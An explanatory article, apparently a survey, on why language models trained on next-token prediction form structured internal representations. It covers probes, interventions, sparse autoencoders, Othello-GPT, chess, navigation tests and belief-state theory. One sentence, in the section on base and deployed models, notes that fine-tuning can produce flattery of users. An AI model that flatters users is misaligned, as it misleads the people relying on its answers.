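# Why Language Models Trained Only to Predict the Next Token Develop Structured Internal Representations

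## What is the puzzle about models trained to predict the next token?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Nobody labels the places, dates or people in the text. Yet researchers keep finding patterns in the internal activity of trained models that track such things, and the reasons are only partly clear. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) calls the success of this kind of training at producing broadly useful representations "incompletely understood".

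### Tokens, the loss and the transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to each token of a sequence given the tokens before it. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model given "The Earth revolves around the" puts high probability on "sun" and much less on unrelated words.

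The training signal is a single number, the cross-entropy loss. For a text with *T* predictions and a model with parameters θ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gives "sun" a probability of 0.25 and the text does continue with "sun". That prediction costs −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 the cost falls to 0.11, and at 0.01 it rises to 4.61. How the model divides the remaining probability makes no difference here: it may put the other 0.75 on "moon" or on "xylophone" for the same 1.39 nats. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each parameter should move to lower it, takes a small step, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

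Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it keeps at each token position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" at the current position, compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted mix of "value" vectors. The second addition comes from a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. With some normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods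 for studying model internals, write layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Each position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so it has no access to the token it has to predict. All positions share the same weights.

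A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally during a run. A representation is the way those activations encode information about something, and a feature is a direction in activation space whose strength tracks some property of the input. We read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of its direction φ with the activation vector.

### What one might have expected

Nothing in the loss formula refers to a concept, and each term in the sum concerns one token. People have argued in more than one way that training should therefore produce something shallow.

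On one view, a language model stores only surface statistics about which strings tend to follow which. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, traces this view through the critical literature, including Bender and colleagues' (2021) claim that a language model stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data. Taken as a claim about the algorithm, this view implies that the model is a very large look-up table with some randomness in the retrieval. A look-up table fails on anything unlike its entries, just as a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

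That prediction has failed in several tests. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, still made legal moves after researchers withheld a quarter of the game tree from its training data. Yetman also describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed a pretrained GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairing was random. The experimenters then rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but preserved the relations between colours. Memorised pairs should not help with the rotated colours, but the model still scored 36%.

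Someone who thinks a model is a lookup table can argue that it retrieves approximate matches. For example, a translation system that groups words by the letter pairs they share will put the unseen word "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it into French correctly. Yetman answers that such grouping already relies on learned representations of the input. This is a fair answer, but it shows only that the system represents letter pairs, which is very different from representing cats. Showing that a model is more than a table therefore doesn't settle what its representations are about, and Yetman stays neutral on that question.

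Even if a model does real computation, one could reasonably expect its activations at a position to hold only what helps predict the immediate next token, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. In a sentence that begins "The senators from the United", whether the subject is singular or plural has almost no bearing on whether "States" comes next, though a few words later it will decide between "was" and "were". A model scored one token at a time might therefore be expected not to represent the subject's number at "United". Rofin and colleagues note that earlier researchers did find models that kept only the information needed to predict the next token on certain synthetic tasks, but found much more on many other tasks and in large language models.

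The puzzle is greater for long contexts, which almost never occur twice. For most of training, the model therefore sees each one with a single continuation rather than a range of plausible ones. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) connects this fact to neural collapse theory, which predicts that under such supervision the final representations retain only information about the output label. If the theory described language models, a soup recipe and a court report that both continue with "the" would end up with the same vector. Language models demonstrably learn and use more structure than that. According to the paper, researchers had not examined this contradiction before.

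### How researchers look inside

Behaviour alone cannot show what a model has learned. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have a map, have tried every road, or have followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work in her town. Someone who knows only that she arrived cannot tell which. Similarly, a model's correct answer does not show how the model produced it, so researchers measure activations directly.

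The linear probe, the oldest of the common tools, is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early version. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the first hidden layer of a translation model encodes the language of its input. The researcher runs the model on many English and French sentences, records the activations *h*, and fits weights *W* and *b* so that *Wh* + *b* predicts each sentence's language, leaving the model unchanged. If the probe predicts well on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about the language.

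Researchers use linear probes because a large nonlinear probe might compute the property itself from other information in the activations, and its success would then reflect the probe's own power. As a check, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the same probe has to learn randomly assigned labels. Barez and colleagues explain that the gap between the two accuracies is what matters, so a probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

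Probes can mislead in other ways too. A linear probe may fail even when the information is present; the *Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than linear ones across several languages. A probe may also succeed by detecting a property that only correlates with the one it was meant to find. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose study Yetman discusses, trained probes on the language model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well until they were tested on negated versions of the same statements, where accuracy dropped sharply and for some probes fell below chance. They had detected something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not in the negated statements.

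Even a perfect probe says nothing about whether the model does anything with the information. Elazar and colleagues made the point in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), and proposed a remedy: take the information out and see what happens. This is an intervention, a change to activations during a run that tests whether the model's output depends on them. If a probe has found direction *w*, the researcher replaces the activation *h* by

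$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which deletes the component of *h* along *w*, and lets the run continue. Activation patching works by substitution. The researcher runs the model on one input that has the property and one that lacks it, copies the relevant part of the activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. Neither method is free of trouble. If an erasure changes nothing, the model may have kept a second copy elsewhere, and if it changes a lot, the edit may have damaged something besides its target.

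Recent experiments show that how well a probe decodes information from a model can differ greatly from how much the model uses it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary least-squares probes with ridge regression, a variant that penalises large weights. The ordinary probes decoded their target, but interventions along their directions failed. In a toy transformer, this happened even when the training data included every possible example. Interventions along the ridge probes' directions mostly worked, provided the researchers used intervention results to set the size of the penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers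 trained to count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count easily, but swapping those activations had little effect.

Probes and most interventions require the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, usually several times larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. An encoder *E* produces the feature strengths *z* = *E*(*h*), a decoder *D* rebuilds the activation from them, and training minimises

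$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of *z* to zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature.

There is reason for some suspicion about the names given to sparse autoencoder features. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder may never activate, and that often fewer than half the features reappear when the random seed changes. A feature that appears to mean "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently outperform plain linear baselines on probing tasks, which are what those baselines are designed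 for. Sparse autoencoders are good for finding candidate features that nobody thought to look for, but testing whether the model relies on a candidate again requires an intervention.

### Present, arranged, used

The claim that a language model "represents" the calendar or the map of the world can mean three things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some decoder can recover it from the activations. This alone shows little about what the model has learned. A list of moves already determines the position on a game board, for example, so the information was in the input before the first layer processed it. Success with a linear probe is more interesting because it means the layers have put the information into a form that is easy to read.

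A stronger claim is that the information is arranged in a regular way. Later years might lie further along some direction, or similar colours might sit close together, so that relations among activations mirror relations among the things they stand for. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against making too much of such mirroring, because correspondences of this kind are everywhere and some will be coincidence. Others may be by-products. For example, activations for colour words could mirror how people use the words, and that usage could in turn mirror the colours. Williams accepts a correspondence as representation only if the system uses it and that use explains why the system succeeds at its task.

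The strongest claim is that the model uses the information. If it does, changes to the activations should alter the output in the way their supposed content predicts. It is not enough that the output changes in some way. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk, which is a use of the map but has nothing to do with the streets on it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for a representation: it carries information, the model uses that information, and the representation can be wrong. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) pairs each criterion with an experiment. A working probe supports the first, and a drop in performance after erasure supports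 the second. For the third, the researcher pushes the activations towards the correct label and looks for an improvement. In the waltz example, the model would now accept the sentence.

A model can also use information that is stored in an irregular way, as the counting experiment suggests, so evidence that a model uses information does not by itself show that the information is regularly arranged.

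### Base models, deployed models and the word "only"

Rofin and colleagues write that large language models are "usually pretrained" on next-token prediction. A model with only this training is called a base model. The models that the public talks to are trained further, typically on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to human ratings or success at tasks. The reward in reinforcement learning can depend on a whole answer, so the argument that the training signal covers only one token at a time no longer holds. Harding observes that pretraining and later training have different objectives, which makes it harder to say which task a model's internal states were shaped to perform.

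A feature found in a deployed chatbot is weak evidence about next-token prediction, since later training may have created or strengthened it. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, arise during fine-tuning. They also describe methods for comparing the features of two models, which researchers have used to see what fine-tuning changed. It is cleaner to look for the feature in the base model, because finding it there shows that next-token prediction was enough to produce it.

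The word "next" also needs care. Much of the older probing literature studied BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so its results apply more to token prediction in general than to left-to-right prediction. In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, training usually applies no next-token loss to the image inputs.

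## Do models trained only on game moves or programs track the state behind the text?

A list of moves in a board game does not show the board, so a reader has to follow the pieces from the start of the game to work out which moves are legal next. A short program can do the same and give the true position at every step. This makes games convenient for studying what next-token prediction produces, because the researcher controls all the text and knows the exact state behind it. Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained language models on chess transcripts and found that the models usually predicted legal moves, but they did not examine the form of any internal representation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internal representations of a model trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise.

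### The Othello-GPT experiment

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses the turn. Whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves, but the colour of its disc depends on every flip since it was placed, and a single move can flip discs on the far side of the board.

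Li and colleagues turned each game into a sentence of at most 60 words, using a vocabulary with one word for each square that players can fill. They did not tell the model which squares are neighbours, such as C4 and B4. They trained two versions of a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, one on about 112,000 championship games and the other on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

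On games held out from training, the synthetic version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, so the training data may have included some of the test positions, but it did not include the test sequences.

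The next step was to train probes to predict from the activations whether each square of the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly. Their error never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for the same probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% on the synthetic version and 9.4% on the championship version, but never got below 25.4% on the untrained network.

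Because the probe is nonlinear, it may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern, discussed in the previous section, about this case. The results from the untrained network are some evidence against it, because that network's activations also carry traces of the moves, and a probe able to work out the flips by itself should have had some success there. But training might only have put the moves into a form that made the flips easier for the probe to work out, so Li and colleagues turned to interventions.

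They took a position *B* and chose a target *B′* that differed in one square. Holding the probe fixed, they then adjusted the activation *x* by gradient descent until the probe reported *B′*:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $L_{CE}$ its cross-entropy loss and α the step size. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last.

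They compared the model's top *N* moves with the *N* moves that were legal on the edited board and counted the mistakes. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, the edits cut the average from 2.68 mistakes to 0.12. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The impossible positions are stronger evidence because they could not have occurred in any training game. To predict moves there, the model must have combined the edited square with the rest of the board by some rule. This supports the strongest of the three claims, that the model uses the information. Li and colleagues also used the edits to measure how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship version, many others mattered too, which makes sense because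 that model has to predict the moves of players who are trying to win.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed that some of the model's neurons were active on every other move. One of them, in layer 5, responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move. When Nanda trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move, it was nearly perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's positions once its output was reversed.

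Coding each disc relative to the player about to move suits a model that has to predict both players' moves. If every disc on the board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's, so the model can use the same weights to find legal moves at every position in the sequence. If it coded discs as black or white, it would need one set of detectors for black's moves and another for white's.

The algebra also explains why a linear probe for black and white fails. Let *r* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *s* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The absolute colour, with +1 for black, is the product

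$$c = r \cdot s$$

A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the values in the activations, and no weighted sum of *r* and *s* gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Nanda suspects that the 2022 probe did so, which would mean that a small part of the computation happened in the probe rather than in the model.

The right coding also made the edits simpler. Nanda reversed the activation's coordinate along a single direction after layer 4 and changed nothing else, and the model predicted moves that fitted the new board. Nanda describes this as the weakest part of the work because it rests on case studies and needed some tuning. Before the result was known, researchers disagreed about whether the board was stored linearly. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation,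 while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

Later work has made the case for the relative coding stronger. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of each probe's score a simple predictor could match without working out any flips. This predictor knew which squares players had filled, who filled them and how long ago, so it saw the board as it would be if no disc ever changed colour. It got 80% of squares right on the black/white/empty task, against 46% for always giving the commonest answer. Garg's linear black/white probe scored 74%, below this floor, and so gave no evidence that the model had computed flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored 98.6%, where the floor was 81%. Garg expresses the result as the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

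$$U = \frac{0.986 - 0.81}{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.92$$

The nonlinear black/white probe closed only 45% of its gap. A baseline with rough rules for flips would score higher and lower these figures, but it would have to be very good to account for 98.6%.

*MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on more than one version of the game. The researchers edited the models' internal board by adding a probe's direction to the activations at every layer. A probe trained on classic Othello edited boards in a variant called DelFlank about as accurately as it edited classic ones, even though the two games' probes pointed in only moderately similar directions. The models apparently reused one representation of the board across games. Work cited in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head,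 and clearer ones in deeper models.

### Chess, programs and other language models

Random Othello games leave out most of what makes real text hard to predict. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models to predict the next character in transcripts of real chess games. Linear probes recovered the board, and editing the internal board changed the moves to match, which is further evidence that such models use the board state they represent. The models had also learned to estimate how skilled the players were. Skill isn't part of the rules of chess, but it affects which move comes next, so estimating it improves prediction. When Karvonen added a "skill" direction to the activations, the model's win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6.

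In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came with a few examples of the grid before and after a run, but the text never showed the grid in between. As training went on, probes became better at reading these intermediate states from the model's activations.

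Jin and Rinard tested whether the probes were interpreting the programs themselves by swapping the meanings of the commands and training new probes to predict the states the programs would then produce. If the probes did all the interpreting, they should have predicted both versions equally well, but the new probes did worse. This is good evidence that the information is present in the model and that the model did much of the computation needed to derive it, but it does not show that the model uses the grid when it writes the next command.

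In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' learned features to squares of the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the features were very similar across models. This supports the claim that the features are arranged regularly, and makes it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one small network.

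### Nearly perfect predictions from a broken map

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model tracks the state behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat the world as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which tokens are valid in each state and which state each token leads to. They prove that a model which allows exactly the valid tokens after every possible sequence has recovered the whole automaton. But a model that comes very close to this standard may still be far from recovering it.

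Their example is a game with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 regardless of earlier moves does not track the board at all, yet its moves are valid in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that cover more than the next token. For compression, they take two sequences that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For distinction, they take two sequences that lead to different states and check whether the model correctly separates the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. They ran these tests on transformers trained to predict turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Some models were trained on the shortest routes between two points, some on the shortest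 routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and some on random walks. The last column below gives the share of routes that were valid when they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one 10% of the time.

| Training routes | Valid next turn | Probe reads location | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
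| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a linear probe finds the current intersection 91% of the time, yet the model rarely treats two routes to the same place alike. The location information does not guide the model's predictions the way a map would. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, looked much more like Manhattan.

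The tests arguably require something that training never rewarded. They count a turn as allowed only if the model gives it more than 1% probability, and a model trained on shortest paths has good reason to give less than that to a legal turn in the wrong direction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) offers a method that avoids such thresholds, which it describes as sensitive. The detour results are harder to explain this way. With about one turn in ten forced, fewer than one in ten of the routes from the two shortest-path models were still legal, and a preference for short routes alone would not cause that.

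Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to both Othello models from 2022. The model trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The synthetic-data model did well on both compression and distinction and kept producing near-perfect games after such replacements. Most claims about an internal board are based on this second model, which passed the tests that critics often cite against it.

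The amount and variety of training data probably explain much of the difference. Random play and random walks reach unusual states by many routes, and a model has to track the state accurately to predict what can happen there. Expert players and taxi drivers with a destination follow a narrower set of paths. The Othello model trained on championship games also had far fewer games to learn from, so we can't separate the effects of amount and variety using the Othello results alone. The Manhattan comparison has the same problem, because the random-walk dataset was the largest.

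### States that allow the same next moves

A model may track the state well enough for its original task but not rely on it when learning new ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a trained model on a small sample of games with these labels, and examined its predictions for other games. If the model bases its predictions on the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. Over many random labellings, it should not consistently give different boards the same label.

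Vafa and colleagues scored both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for telling boards apart. A transformer without pretraining, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining gave no advantage on the first measure and a disadvantage on the second. Pretraining did raise the first score for other architectures, from 0.23 to 0.63 for a simple recurrent network and from 0.30 to 0.68 for Mamba, a newer architecture that also carries a running state, but both became worse at telling boards apart.

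The researchers suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a model can predict the next move at that step equally well without telling them apart. All the models treated such boards as more alike than boards with different legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba models to output the full board. The predicted boards often had errors, but even then their legal moves frequently matched those of the true board.

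This result is compatible with linear probes reading 98.6% of squares correctly, because probing and fine-tuning measure different things. A probe reads a frozen model and can find the directions that encode the board even if they are small compared with the rest of the activations. Fine-tuning changes the model and favours whatever is easiest to build on, which may well be the legal moves. A model can therefore represent the board and use it to predict moves, even if the board has little influence on how the model learns something new. A later section covers the gradient explanation for why the stored board is fragile where the next move does not depend on it.

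The models may also differ. The 2025 paper gives the share of top predictions that are legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, while the original synthetic model reached 99.99%. If the lower figure is right, weaker training could explain some of the poor scores.

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as a simple function of the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor, and a search for the formula that best described them produced a nonsensical one. The search also produced a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered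 Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't automatically yield the laws behind the data. It is weaker evidence that the model has no representation of the planets' state, because a forecaster can extend an ellipse from past positions without computing any force, much as Kepler did before Newton.

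### A board kept by many local rules

If the synthetic model does track the board, it may do so with many separate rules, each for a particular pattern of squares, as Lin and colleagues argued in a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. A programmer would instead write one general procedure that looks along each of the eight directions from the new disc and flips any trapped discs. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes one circuit in which a neuron in an early MLP becomes active after a flanking move and updates the stored board so that the trapped discs change sides.

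The neuron that led Nanda to the relative coding follows a rule of this kind. It seemed to require that C0 is blank, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine". Those squares lie on one diagonal, so the neuron detects one way C0 can be a legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes fitting a decision tree to each neuron to find which combination of squares activates it. The neurons that check for flanking were mainly in layers 5 and 6. This fits the paper's account, drawn from earlier work, that the model first updates its representation of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

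The rule for legal moves in Othello is a list of local conditions. A move is legal if at least one line from the square holds a run of opposing discs with a friendly disc at the end. Neurons that each check one line are a reasonable way to implement this rule, so it seems too harsh to deny, as some critics do, that the model has a world model because it chooses moves with local rules. The objection has more force against the way the model updates its board. A general procedure would work even on new patterns, but a model that relies on a collection of special cases has to learn each pattern separately and may fail on rare ones.

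Over 1,000 games, Cao and colleagues added up all the probability that the model gave to illegal moves. The total grew as games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate from 2022, which counts only the most probable move, but the model's grasp of the rules is less complete than one would conclude from that rate alone. Long chains of flips late in the game may partly explain the increase, though Cao and colleagues did not test this.

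Cao and colleagues also fed the model illegal moves and looked for traces in the activations. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguished among moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. A detector trained without labels, which measures how much the activations change from one move to the next, did much worse. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The best of eight sparse autoencoders raised this to about 75%. These results show that the activations contain information about legality, but the researchers leave whether the model uses it to future work.

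### Why it helps that the text hides the state

Othello transcripts never show the board, so the model has to keep track of it, and this may matter a great deal. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, compared training with and without visible states. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a general rule, such as "left undoes right". If going left from state 2 leads to state 1, then going right from state 1 must lead back to state 2. They left 5% of such steps out of training and tested whether the model could infer them.

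In one format, the text gave the state after every action, and the model predicted the next state. It learned the training steps perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing ones, for every rule except the trivial one, in which two actions are identical. In the other format, the text gave only the starting state and the actions, so the model had to infer the states in between. With paths of two actions, accuracy on the missing steps averaged 96% for rules about undoing, reordering and combining actions. The training data contained the same paths in both formats. A model can store each step as a separate fact when every state is visible, but a shared rule becomes useful when it has to infer the states.

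Othello-GPT resembles the second case, although it predicts moves and Detkov and Thomson's models predicted states. Hidden states are only a partial remedy. Rules about repetition, such as "three turns bring you back", never carried over to missing steps. Accuracy fell from 95% to 49% when the model had to infer one missing step before it could infer another, though training on paths of four actions brought it back to 95%.

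Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. Some training sentences named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") and others left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). With the first wording, the models inferred about 1% of the missing facts. With the second, they inferred 73% of missing grandparents and 45% of missing predecessors and successors, but still failed to conclude from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines's child is Dana. The models were trained on next-token prediction in both cases, and only the wording differed.

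## What does a perfect next-token predictor need to know?

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board position, so a careful reader can always work out the state behind the text. Most text gives only clues about the state behind it. Three chapters into a detective story, a reader may suspect the nephew without ruling out the butler, and a good prediction of the next sentence has to allow for both. Hidden Markov models are simple sources of text for which we can calculate this kind of uncertainty exactly.

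### Hidden states and belief states

A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states and a vocabulary of tokens. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. One matrix per token describes the whole process:

$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = \Pr(\text{emit } x \text{ and go to state } j \mid \text{now in state } i)$$

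Suppose the observer knows these matrices. The belief state is the list of probabilities that the observer assigns to the hidden states after seeing the sequence so far. If we write it as a row vector η, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state after a token *x*:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The numerator gives, for each state, the probability that the process emitted *x* and ended up there. The denominator is the sum of these probabilities (**1** is a column of ones), so dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one. It is also the probability that the observer gave to *x* before seeing it, so the same calculation provides the next-token predictions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) calls η the predictive vector, a name that also covers sources more general than hidden Markov models. Two contexts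 with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions about every future token.

Take a process with two hidden states. The first emits "0" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2; otherwise they emit "1". After each emission, the state persists with probability 0.8. An observer who starts from even odds and sees a "0" should now believe that the first state emitted it with probability

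$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.818$$

The process may have switched states since then, so the probability that it is now in the first state is 0.818 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2, or about 0.691. The probability that the next symbol is "0" is therefore 0.691 × 0.9 + 0.309 × 0.2 ≈ 0.684, up from 0.55 at the start. The matrix formula combines the update on the observed "0" with the possible switch. The rows of $T^{(0)}$ are (0.72, 0.18) and (0.04, 0.16), so the numerator is (0.38, 0.17), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.691, 0.309).

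The order of the tokens matters, so counting them would not be enough. After "1, 0" the probability of being in the first state is 0.572, but after "0, 1" it is 0.331, because the latest token is the best evidence about the current state.

### Equal predictions, different futures

In the two-state example, a predictor could discard the belief state and keep only its next-token prediction, because the belief can be recovered from the prediction. If *b* is the probability that the predictor assigns to the first state, then the next token is "0" with probability 0.2 + 0.7*b*, which we can solve for *b*.

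In some processes, a perfect predictor must keep information that doesn't affect the next token. Suppose every sequence starts with A or B, with equal probability, followed by a blank and then the first letter again. A blank always follows either letter, so a predictor that discarded the letter would still predict the blank perfectly. But its average loss on the last token would be at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because it could only guess between A and B.

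*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a subtler example, a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "0, 1" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "1, 0" can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit, in which case the next token is 0, or the fixed 0, in which case the next token is 1. The two cases are equally likely. Both observers therefore give 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each, the first because the next token is random and the second because the position in the cycle is unknown. But the first observer is certain that the token after that will be 0, while the second gives 0 a probability of only 25%.

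A perfect next-token predictor needs all the information in the past that bears on any part of the future, even though each term of the loss covers a single token. The probability of a future sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so if two contexts give a sequence different probabilities, their next-token probabilities must differ at some point along it. A predictor that had lost the distinction between the two contexts would be wrong at that point.

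Shai and colleagues take this argument from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction. An earlier theorem from that field applies to recurrent networks, which pass one state from each step to the next. To predict the next token as well as possible, such a network must hold in its state all the information from the past that helps predict the whole future. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that an optimal transformer holds this information at each position, spread across the layers of the residual stream.

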